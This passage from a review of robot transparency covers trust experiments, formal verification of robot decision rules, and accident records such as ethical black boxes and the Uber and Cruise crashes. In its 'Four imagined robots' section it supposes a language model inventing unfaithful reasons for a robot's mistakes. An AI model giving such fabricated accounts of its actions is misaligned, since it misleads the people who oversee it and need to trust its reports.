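The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' participants could put on protective gear, but Wright and colleagues' participants only watched, so they could not use the robot's reasoning to avoid the consequences of an error. All the robots on the training course also explained their actions, reasons and expected outcomes. The more transparent version only added the underlying logic, so the experiment did not compare an explanation with none. When Wang and colleagues' robots gave no explanation, people trusted the faulty one much less than the faultless one, which fits the later result. Extra transparency did increase trust on the training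 course when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

A lasting drop in trust after one error can also be reasonable. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate reliability from a short record, gives (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. A robot that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an estimated reliability of 92%. One failure lowers this to 85%, and it takes about ten more successes to raise it to 91%.

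An explanation may help trust in a robot recover, even if it doesn't prevent trust from falling. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount with or without an explanation, but recovered better when the robot had given one. This finding may not apply to errors, which usually lack the good reason that a refusal can have.

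### Confidence information that didn't help

In the scouting task, a confidence percentage worked as well as a report of what the sensors had detected. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a different result, from a study of 131 students at the University of Western Australia. In the laboratory's usual task, a program that is right 75% of the time recommends one of two vehicles for a mission. About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and these figures matched how often the program was right.

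Each student did 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with one that showed the program's calculations. The fuller display raised d′, the measure of how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, from 1.81 to 2.15. As in the laboratory's other experiments, the gain came from students accepting correct advice more often. They rejected wrong advice about as often as with the basic display (73% compared with 72%). Confidence information made no overall difference to d′, which averaged 1.98 with it and 1.99 without.

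The students did use the information, but they became more sceptical without getting better at spotting errors. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted less of its correct advice, 87% compared with 91%, and took longer to decide.

The structure of the task probably explains much of this. Either wrong choice of vehicle was equally bad, so advice was worth following if it was more than 50% likely to be right, whereas the gear example requires 90% for a "safe" report. Advice that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss. Low confidence was therefore a reason to check the program's calculations, but not to reject its advice. By the standard formulas of signal detection theory, the confidence labels would have raised accuracy by less than two percentage points even for an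 ideal user who was as good as these students at spotting errors.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots got advice about ice on their aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, but low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots could improve their results by disagreeing with low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. They were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability, but their strategy also made them reject low-confidence advice that was correct.

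### Numbers that hide the difference

The ship experiments by Pharmer and colleagues varied both reliability and transparency. In one of them, 56 students had to avoid collisions with another ship, and half of them saw the program's confidence in each recommendation. The program was worse at harder problems:

| Problem | Confidence shown | How often the advice was right | Students followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
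| Easy | 75 to 80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 70 to 74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Difficult | 65 to 69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The confidence figures had no significant effect on how often students followed the program, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it. Students followed it less on difficult problems whether or not they saw the figures. Pharmer and colleagues think the students had learned from feedback after each problem that the program made more errors on difficult ones. The figures also understated how much the program's reliability differed between problems. Confidence varied by at most 15 percentage points while actual reliability varied by 41, and advice labelled "75%" was never wrong.

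An explanation given in advance seemed to help more. In an earlier version of the task, students followed correct advice to turn left only 48% of the time, because it broke a navigation rule they had learned. Pharmer and colleagues added that rule to the program's calculations and told a new group of 72 students about it. This group followed such advice 61% of the time. However, these were separate experiments and the program had also changed, so the explanation may not account for the whole increase.

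*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* gives a little direct evidence that the quality of the confidence information matters. Participants worked with two image-labelling programs that were both 80% accurate, but one was better at recognising when it was likely to be wrong. In the first round, which had only eight participants, people trusted that program about 34% more and were less likely to help it unnecessarily or to leave it alone when it needed help.

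### What a person can do instead

The tasks also differ in what a person can do when the robot's confidence is low:

| Experiment | Low-confidence advice | Best response | Did confidence information help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "Safe", but with conflicting sensor readings | Wear the gear | Yes, with the faulty robot |
| McGuirl and Sarter | Right 25% of the time | Usually disagree | Yes |
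| Tatasciore and colleagues | Right 60% of the time | Follow it unless a check finds an error | No |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Right 59% of the time | Follow it unless the other turn is clearly safer | No |

Protective gear is an unusually good alternative, because it works even if the person doesn't know whether there are gunmen in the building. In most of the other tasks, she can only replace the robot's judgement with her own, which may be no better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence advice but did not improve their decisions. People struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about.

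People's confidence in their own judgement also affects whether they accept an AI system's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions and then saw an AI system's answers. When the two differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they were least sure of their own, and 36% of the time if they were most sure. Using confidence to decide whether to switch is a good strategy only for people who can tell when they are right.

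Specific evidence may help people more than a confidence percentage. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI teammates, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Neither of these 2026 studies involved a robot, and people answering questions on a screen have more time to weigh evidence than most robots would give them.

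### When the robot is usually right

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues at the same Australian laboratory tested reliability and transparency together more directly. They gave 193 people a program that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Some saw only the program's final scores, while others also saw how it had calculated them. People who saw only the scores made less use of correct advice from the weaker program than from the better one. Showing the calculations removed this difference, so people no longer dismissed the weaker program's correct advice too readily.

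Seeing the calculations did not protect people from trusting the better program too much. Among people who saw them, those with the weaker program rejected 76% of its wrong advice, but those with the better program rejected only 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the calculations when the program was usually right, though they did not track where people looked. Checking less may be a sensible use of time if most checks find nothing and an error loses a few points, but it is much less sensible if an error can kill someone.

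Trust followed a different pattern here than in the scouting missions. After 120 missions with feedback on each, people trusted the better program more than the weaker one (3.14 out of 5 compared with 2.30), and showing the calculations did not change their trust.

Telling people how well calibrated they are does not seem to solve the problem. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), also from the University of Western Australia, reports that such feedback neither helped people use a program's advice more accurately nor added to the benefit of transparency. Designers may sometimes help more by making precautions quicker. If the protective gear took 10 seconds instead of 60, it would be worth wearing whenever the chance of danger exceeded 1.7%, and the scout's teammate could wear it almost every time without judging how much to believe the robot.

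## Whether transparency and verification support each other

Engineers who verify a robot, like its operators, could benefit from seeing its reasons. If the program states those reasons explicitly, engineers can check them. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a principle, which representatives of Britain's nuclear regulator helped to write, that a robot's autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". This implies that the two qualities are compatible, and many researchers go further, arguing that transparency makes verification easier.

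### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. To verify a robot's decisions, an engineer needs a specification and a model of how the robot decides.
2. In a transparent design, the rules behind each decision are explicit and open to inspection.
3. Explicit rules can serve as the model, or a program can translate them into one.

It follows that transparent designs are easier to verify.

"Transparent" has a narrower meaning in the second premise than in the IEEE standard. A care robot with an excellent manual and an unreadable neural network can reach the standard's first level for users, but a model checker cannot verify the robot from its manual. The argument applies only to robots whose decision rules people can inspect.

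In Luckcuck and colleagues' design for a nuclear rover, the same BDI plans are used for both explanation and verification. When an inspector asks the rover why it can't go somewhere, the answer lets the inspector check whether the agent obeyed a rule in that case. A model checker can then establish whether the agent obeys the rule in every case.

Verification can also make a robot more transparent. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating the proved properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can judge whether engineers proved the right ones. For example, an inspector who reads that the rover "will eventually believe that it has reached the goal" may notice the word "believe" and ask how the rover knows where it is.

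### A robot with an ethical layer

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a robot to show that one design could be both transparent and verifiable. An ordinary controller proposes tasks, such as walking to an object. Before the robot acts, a separate ethical layer compares the tasks and picks one. Engineers can verify this layer without verifying the rest of the controller. It has four modules:

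- The simulation module predicts where each task would leave the robot and a nearby human.
- The planner module adds new tasks if all the proposed ones would leave the human in danger.
- The decision module, a BDI program written in Python, chooses the best task.
- The recorder logs the robot's beliefs, the rule it applied and the results of each comparison.

The decision module follows Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws. The robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers chose them because they are simple and well known, but acknowledge that the laws are a poor code of ethics.

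To compare two tasks, the module first checks how close each would leave the human to danger. If both are safe enough, it checks which one better obeys any order, and then which is safer for the robot. If these checks don't settle the choice, the robot prefers to reach the meeting point early and wait, provided the human is far from danger. When the human is close to danger, the robot prefers a short walk because it might fall over.

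An earlier version of the robot combined all these measures into a single score. If one task scored 7.3 and another 7.1, nobody could tell from the scores whether the human's safety had determined the choice. The scores also made model checking difficult, because they could take a huge number of values. With ordered rules, each comparison has only three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. The change made the decisions easier to understand and to check. This is good evidence for the argument, although it comes from a single robot.

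### Five experiments

The researchers tested the design with two small NAO humanoid robots, one playing the ethical robot and the other the human. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained a "dangerous" object, A, and a safe one, B. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the other robot.

| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal is A, and the human stands still | Went to B to protect itself |
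| The human orders it to go to A | Went to A despite the danger |
| The human walks towards A | Blocked the human's path, then went to B |
| The human walks towards A after ordering the robot to go there | Blocked the human's path first, then obeyed |
| The human walks towards A, and the extra rules are switched on | Chose a meeting point where it could wait longer |

In the third experiment, the controller proposed going to A or B, but the simulation predicted that the human would reach danger either way. The planner therefore added three points where the robot could intercept the human. The farthest was too close to A. The other two would keep the human safe, so the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. The "human" stopped when the robot came within half a metre.

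The simulation's walking times were inaccurate, so the robot arrived from the side instead of waiting on the path. It still arrived in time because it re-evaluated its choice about once a second. With the extra rules on, it met the human on the path, but much closer to A. The researchers had also relaxed the safety threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre for that experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

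The paper reports one trial of each experiment, which it describes as representative of several. The trials show that the design can work, but not how often it does.

### What the researchers proved and assumed

The researchers used a model checker to test the decision module against one property for each law. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, they gave up after a week.

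Bremner and colleagues then assumed that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 beats task 3, and that no two tasks beat each other. Without these assumptions, the checker had quickly found cases in which the robot chose nothing because no task was best. With them, the model had about 1.7 million states, and the proofs for three tasks took between 64 and 76 hours each. In a supplement, they justify the assumptions from ordinary facts about distance and time. But their argument also requires that no two tasks ever tie exactly on any measure, and they left removing this condition to later work.

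| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the decision module apply the laws in the right order? | Proved for two tasks, and for three with the added assumptions |
| Does the checked model match the Python program? | A program translated the rules automatically, but nobody proved the translation correct |
| Do the simulated outcomes match reality? | Assumed, and the predicted walking times were wrong |
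| Does the human walk straight towards an object, unaware of the danger? | Assumed |
| Would a person stop if the robot blocked the way? | Assumed, and a second robot played the person |

The researchers consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three. In the rescue experiments, however, the module chose among five: A, B and the three meeting points. The rules compare tasks in pairs, so the result probably extends to five, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

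An explicit specification also lets readers find mistakes in it. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2019), the property for the first law is that the chosen task either keeps the human out of serious danger or is less dangerous for the human than the alternative. The printed formula has the two tasks the wrong way round, so read literally, it forbids the robot from choosing the safer task. This must be a misprint, because a correct program would have failed that check. The formula for the third law seems to confuse the human's danger with the robot's. A model checker wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the situation in the printed formula never arises if the robot obeys the first law, so the formula is trivially true. The verification files are in a public archive, so readers can look up what the researchers actually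 checked.

### Networks that nobody can read

One objection is that engineers can already verify some systems that no person understands. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, and nobody can tell from the weights why it advises a left turn. Yet three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of about two minutes per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

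So the argument is wrong if it means that people must be able to read the model. A network's weights are already an exact model of how it decides, and a tool can calculate with them. The tool still needs a specification, which is easy to write for ACAS Xu because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft and its five outputs are scores for possible turns. An engineer can write a rule about a distant aircraft without knowing what any neuron does.

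Verification is much harder for larger neural networks that work from images. In one set of 60 difficult questions about image classifiers, the best tool settled 38, and those questions concerned only small changes to a picture. Transparent rules have an advantage here because they contain terms such as "person in corridor" that engineers can use in a specification.

The verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The overall winner did so once, and one early-stage tool did so 955 times. Anyone can check a counterexample fairly easily by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that none exists, there is usually nothing comparable to check. Engineers may not need to understand the network, but they need evidence that the tool is right. Ladner and colleagues' long-term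 goal is to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

### Checking outcomes without reasons

Another objection is that engineers can often check what a robot does without considering its reasons. In a simulated warehouse described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a runtime monitor checked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker. The monitor needed their positions and a minimum distance, and would work equally well whether a list of rules or a neural network controlled the robot.

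A monitor works when sensors can measure the harm and something can stop the robot in time. It can't easily detect that a triage program recommended the wrong test, because it may take days for anyone to learn which test was right. A doctor who can see the program's reasons might find the error immediately. Monitors can also be too strict. The workshop report warns that developers may constrain a system so heavily that it is safe only because it is "no longer meaningfully autonomous".

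Even so, the objection shows that developers can gather safety evidence without first making the design readable. If a company already uses an opaque controller, a monitor is probably a better first step than an explanation feature.

### A clear model of the wrong robot

A model of a robot can also be easy to read but inaccurate. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the 25-square grid used to verify an earlier ethical robot gave very different probabilities from the physical experiments. The original decision code was entangled with the rest of the Python program, which made it hard to extract an accurate model.

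Their later robot reduced this problem by keeping the ethical rules separate and translating them automatically. But the rules depend on the simulation, and its prediction would be wrong if a person stepped around the robot. The log might then accurately record that the robot chose its task because the simulation predicted that the person would stop.

One remedy is to monitor the assumptions. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write the assumptions once and use them in both the model checker and a runtime monitor. If people start walking around the robot, the monitor can report that the proof doesn't cover the situation. Explicit assumptions make this possible, so transparency helps here too, but only if somebody compares the model with the real robot.

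Explicit decisions therefore make it easier to verify how a robot decides, mainly because they leave fewer cases to check and supply the terms for writing a specification. Verification is also possible without them, and they don't guarantee that the robot will behave as the model predicts.

### Four imagined robots

Some people draw a stronger conclusion and treat transparency and reliability as substitutes. One version is that a good explanation is evidence that a robot is reliable. Another is that a robot with proven reliability needs no explanation. Four imagined robots that carry blood samples from hospital wards to laboratories show the problems with both:

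| Robot | Samples delivered correctly | Can staff find out why it acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 999 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Birch | 900 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Cedar | 999 in 1,000 | No |
| Elm | 900 in 1,000 | No |

Birch takes a sample to Laboratory 6 instead of Laboratory 8 and explains, "I read the label as Laboratory 6." The explanation is clear and faithful, but Birch still misdelivers one sample in ten. Someone who judged Birch by its explanations might buy it instead of Cedar, which makes a hundredth as many mistakes.

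An explanation is evidence of reliability only to the extent that reliable robots are more likely to give it. Suppose half the robots on the market are as reliable as Alder and half are as unreliable as Birch. If 90% of the reliable ones and 80% of the unreliable ones explain themselves well, then the chance that a robot with good explanations is reliable is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

This is hardly better than the 50% the buyer started with. If a robot instead makes 50 deliveries without a mistake, the chance that it is reliable rises to more than 99%, because an unreliable robot would do this only about once in 200 attempts.

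Fluent explanations are even weaker evidence if they may be unfaithful. If a language model invented reasons for Elm's mistakes, staff who only listened to the robots could not tell Elm from Birch. Luckcuck and colleagues mention research in which explanations compensated for mildly undesirable behaviour. Such explanations may help people accept a robot that must take an awkward route, but they could also persuade people to keep using Birch. The scouting experiment showed that people can trust a faulty robot almost as much as a faultless one.

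A faithful explanation is much better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. An engineer who hears Birch's remark about Laboratory 6 knows to check how Birch reads labels, and a repair might make Birch as reliable as Alder. Elm makes as many mistakes as Birch does now, but its engineers have to guess where to start looking for the cause.

The claim that proven reliability makes explanations unnecessary is more plausible. People use lifts without needing to know why they stop at a particular floor. If the hospital had to choose between Birch and Cedar, it should normally choose Cedar. Even if a nurse used Birch's explanations to catch 90 of every 100 mistakes, ten samples in every 1,000 would still go astray, compared with one for Cedar.

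But Cedar's record comes from particular conditions. If the hospital changes the colour of its labels, staff can't find out whether Cedar relies on colour, so they have to test it again. With Alder, they could look this up before changing the labels. And if Cedar makes 100 deliveries a day, it will lose a sample about every ten days without anyone knowing why.

A robot can also reliably meet a specification that is not what people want. Bremner and colleagues' robot walked into danger because a "human" ordered it to, as Asimov's laws require. An explanation would show an onlooker who suspected a malfunction that the robot had worked correctly, and that anyone who disliked the result should change the rules.

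People also need explanations for purposes other than judging reliability, and Cedar's success rate would not serve those purposes. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, explanations help people coordinate with a robot on a shared task and can help settle legal claims. Regulators may also want an explanation of the engineering process, such as whether the developers tested enough.

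### Proving that a robot reports its state correctly

Transparency can be part of a specification. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) extended a formal language for BDI agents so that an agent shows the status and progress of its tasks and alerts people to important events. They then used a model checker to verify these features.

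In the original language, an agent drops an intention when it can do nothing more to pursue it, whether the intention succeeded or failed, so a teammate would only see that the task had disappeared. Archibald and colleagues gave each task one of four statuses: pending, active, success or failure.

They estimate progress by counting steps. Suppose a plan has two actions. The request and the choice of plan also count as steps, so the agent is at three of four steps, or 75%, when it reaches the first action. If this action fails and the agent switches to a plan with three actions, it has completed two of five steps, so progress falls to 40%. This drop reflects a real setback, but the percentage can mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of time, because a ten-minute flight and a one-second grip may each count as one step.

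Their example is a drone that retrieves objects. It can choose among three flight paths, return to base if a sensor fails, or land if its engine fails. Once it believes that it has landed and parked, it should send its position to a human teammate. The model had 44 states, and the checker confirmed these properties:

- The drone never shows a task as pending while working on it.
- If it completes a task, the status eventually becomes success and not failure.
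- If it can't continue a task, the status eventually becomes failure and not success.
- There is always a possible run in which the progress estimate is correct.
- If the drone believes it has parked, it eventually adopts the goal of sending its position.

The progress property requires only that at least one run be correct. The last property does not guarantee that the message arrives or that anyone reads it. All of these properties concern what the drone is doing rather than why it is doing it.

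The example also shows that a robot can be verifiably transparent without being safe. The printed plans don't specify what the drone should do if its sensor and engine both fail. Both emergency plans would then apply, and the one for returning to base is listed first, so the drone could try to fly home with a broken engine and report its status correctly until it crashed.

### Proving an explanation faithful

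To prove that an explanation is faithful, engineers first need a formal definition of "because". For a BDI agent, "I did this because the battery was low" might have to meet three conditions:

1. The agent believed that the battery was low when it chose the action.
2. A low battery was a condition of the plan it chose.
3. If it had not believed this, and everything else had been the same, it would have chosen differently.

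A model checker can test the first two conditions by following one run at a time. Testing the third requires comparing the real run with one in which a single belief is different. Checkers like the one Bremner and colleagues used already go back and try different inputs, but the specification language must also provide a way to compare the results.

The third condition is too strict when a robot has two sufficient reasons. Suppose it returns to its charger because the battery is low and because its operator has ordered it back. Removing either reason would not change the action, so the condition would reject both explanations, though both are true. A better definition would require a reason to belong to a minimal set of conditions sufficient to produce the action. Either reason is sufficient alone, so both would pass.

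Engineers would also have to prove that the explanation leaves out nothing important. A robot that mentions its low battery but not the order may give its operator a false impression. How much the explanation should include depends on the question, so the specification would need a rule for deciding this, such as Winikoff's rule for comparing an action with an alternative. Engineers can check a fixed template that puts the reasons into words, but if a language model rewrites them, each new sentence needs its own check. Even after these checks, only an experiment can show whether people understand the explanation.

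In principle, engineers might also be able to prove that an explanation of some neural networks' decisions is correct, even if nobody can interpret the weights. Suppose someone explains that an ACAS Xu network advised a left turn because the other aircraft was on the right. A tool could check whether the network would still advise a left turn with the other aircraft anywhere on the left and all other inputs unchanged. This kind of comparison often needs properties that use the same network more than once, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the new version of the competition's specification language can express them.

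Proving an explanation is much harder when the input is a camera image. To prove that a car braked because of a pedestrian, engineers would have to define every image that shows the same street without the pedestrian, with the shadow removed and whatever was behind the pedestrian filled in. For now, they can only test particular examples. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes a method in which an AI agent drafts an explanation of a model's decision, then tests each claim in it by querying the model. The agent labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved before it writes the final answer. This is weaker than a proof, since a claim may pass every test and still be wrong. But the agent does the checking instead of the user, who usually cannot query the model.

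## Records for investigating failures

When a robot injures someone, investigators have to reconstruct what it did from the remaining evidence. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) adopts three questions that accident investigators ask in aviation and healthcare: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. A record of the robot's movements mostly answers the first question. If a robot drove into a person, the record may show that it never slowed down. But its camera may have missed her, its brakes may have failed, or its software may have mistaken her for something harmless, and each cause needs a different repair.

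Bremner and colleagues argue that people need records of a robot's sensor data and control processes, and must also be able to follow how the robot got from the data to its decision.

### The investigator levels

The draft of IEEE 7001 sets five levels for what accident investigators should get from a robot. Unlike those for users, these levels build on one another, so a robot at level 4 also meets the first three.

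| Level | What the robot's maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident and can play it back |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators view the log |

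In 2021, Winfield and colleagues judged level 2 technically easy, though many robots didn't meet it. Level 3 was harder because robot logs had no standard format. Level 4 requires access to parts of the control software that outside programmers can't normally reach.

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can log the beliefs and goals it used to choose an action. A trained network's written reasons are weaker evidence of why it acted, so investigators would first have to test whether the text influenced the action.

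### One collision at each level

An invented accident shows what each level adds. A hospital robot carrying linen hits a visitor who is standing in a doorway. Its log contains these lines:

| Time | Distance to nearest object | Speed ordered | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:04 | 3 m | 0.5 m/s | Continue | Nothing within 2.5 m |
| 14:02:06 | 2 m | 0.5 m/s | Continue | Object is a door curtain, which the robot may push aside |
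| 14:02:08 | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | Continue | Object is a door curtain, which the robot may push aside |
| 14:02:10 | 0 m | 0 m/s | Stop | Bumper pressed |

At level 1, investigators have only a video. It shows that the visitor was standing still, so she did not step in front of the robot at the last moment. They can't tell whether the robot detected her.

The level 2 log shows that the laser detected an object six seconds before the collision, that nobody sent the robot a command, and that the motors ran at the speed the software ordered. This rules out the laser and the motors as causes. The planner could still have ordered a stop that a lower layer of the controller lost, but the level 3 log excludes this because it shows that the planner chose to continue three times.

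At level 4, investigators learn that the software mistook the visitor for a curtain. If the logged reason had been "weak laser signal, probably dust", the robot's movements and logged decisions would have been the same, but engineers would have had to fix a different problem. Investigators also need the video, because the log mentions only a curtain.

A level 5 tool might plot the log on a floor plan. Investigators could then notice that the robot reported a curtain in this doorway on every trip, even during a week when the curtain had been taken down for washing. This would suggest that the software relied on a stored map instead of its sensors. Few people would find this pattern by reading thousands of lines of the log.

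### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal status. They call it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to use a robot without one. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield argues that the law should require it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea but left open what to record, how often, for how long and how to protect privacy.

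*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) answers some of these questions with a draft open standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. The recorder keeps one record that identifies the robot and a person responsible for it, one that summarises what the log contains, and many operational records. These can include motor commands and positions, sensor readings, sound, camera images, users' commands, the robot's replies, and its decisions with the reasons for them. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected".

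The draft suggests storing motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and camera images every ten, and logging commands when they occur. Once the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot. The draft lists a robot's answers to questions like "why did you just do that?" among the recorder's benefits, but acknowledges that a robot that consulted its own log to answer them would break this rule.

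Almost every operational field in the draft is optional, including decisions and reasons. A literal reading would allow a log that contained only times and checksums. A checksum is a number calculated from a record to reveal accidental damage. The type used in the draft offers little protection against tampering, because someone who alters a record can easily calculate a new checksum. The draft also sets no rule about who may read the log. These gaps are serious, but the draft was a first version that invited comments.

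The suggested two-second interval between records suits slow robots. An indoor robot moving at half a metre a second covers one metre in that time, whereas a car at 44 miles an hour covers about 39 metres. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues had already said that driverless cars would need their own version of the standard.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

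| Seconds before impact | The software classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
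| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay in case false alarms caused violent manoeuvres. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

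The car detected her early enough to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the software's braking limits imply a stopping distance of roughly 42 metres. A log of only sensor and motor data would have shown that the car could have stopped, but not why it didn't. The recorded classifications and predicted paths showed the discarded positions, and the braking plans showed the one-second delay. A recorder that stored data every two seconds would have captured at most three moments between detection and impact, and might have missed the delay.

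The car also had a camera facing the operator, which recorded her looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Without the software's data, she might have looked like the only cause. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues cite the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger that a human operator takes the blame for failures not entirely in their control.

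The investigators relied on Uber to supply the data and, at their request, a playback of it, much as level 5 would require. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that studied the software: an NTSB investigator, a manager from Uber's self-driving division and a director from Volvo, which built the car. Investigators need the maker's help to interpret such data, but this gives the maker some control over what they learn.

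### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and put her in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi's software had wrongly labelled the crash as a side collision, so the taxi then began to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, according to Luu's summary of an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

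Cruise had video of the dragging, but what it showed officials is partly in dispute. California's vehicle regulator said it saw only part of the video, while Cruise employees said they tried to play all of it but had internet problems. Fortune (2024), citing the law firm's findings, reported that the employees did not mention the dragging aloud because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself".

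Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's consent order, the descriptions in Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging, and Cruise first included it on 3 November. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). In a separate criminal case, it agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

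The recording device worked, but the regulator still received a misleading account. A report that describes a collision but omits the worst part fails the honesty condition in the IEEE definition, however good the data.

Even an exhaustive investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening. A recorder in the car can't capture what is on a screen in an office, so companies that supervise vehicles remotely should record those screens too.

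An investigation that a company pays for can be frank but incomplete. Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators, but the firm's report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors.

### Staged accidents

In the British project RoboTIPS, Winfield, Jirotka and others also tested the ethical black box by staging accidents. In 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot, and two investigators questioned them and examined the robot's log. In 2023, investigators studied an imagined case in which a virus had changed the behaviour of a girl's robotic dog. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the investigators correctly identified the robot's role in the first case and the cause of the dog's misbehaviour in the second.

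*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a third case in more detail. "Paul", a warehouse worker in a powered suit, scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Paul later went back to work alone, and a box fell on his face. The suit's recorder should have logged 12 values every second, but because of a real fault it stored no data from the muscle activity sensors.

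The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed his colleague. The investigators had little confidence in this without the muscle data. They concluded with much more confidence that the suit had lost power in the second accident, because every value in the log fell to zero when Paul was hurt. The organisers had in fact planned to disconnect the suit. However, a faulty recorder could produce similar zeros, so a recorder should also log whether it is working properly.

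The investigators made four recommendations:

- Colleagues should keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the suit.
- Workers should have to obey a manager who tells them to stop or wait for a supervisor.
- A power failure should not make the suit freeze under load.
- An alarm should tell the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

These exercises show that investigators can use such logs, but not how much the logs help, because no team investigated the same accident without a log. The organisers could test this by having two teams interview the same witnesses and giving the log to only one team.

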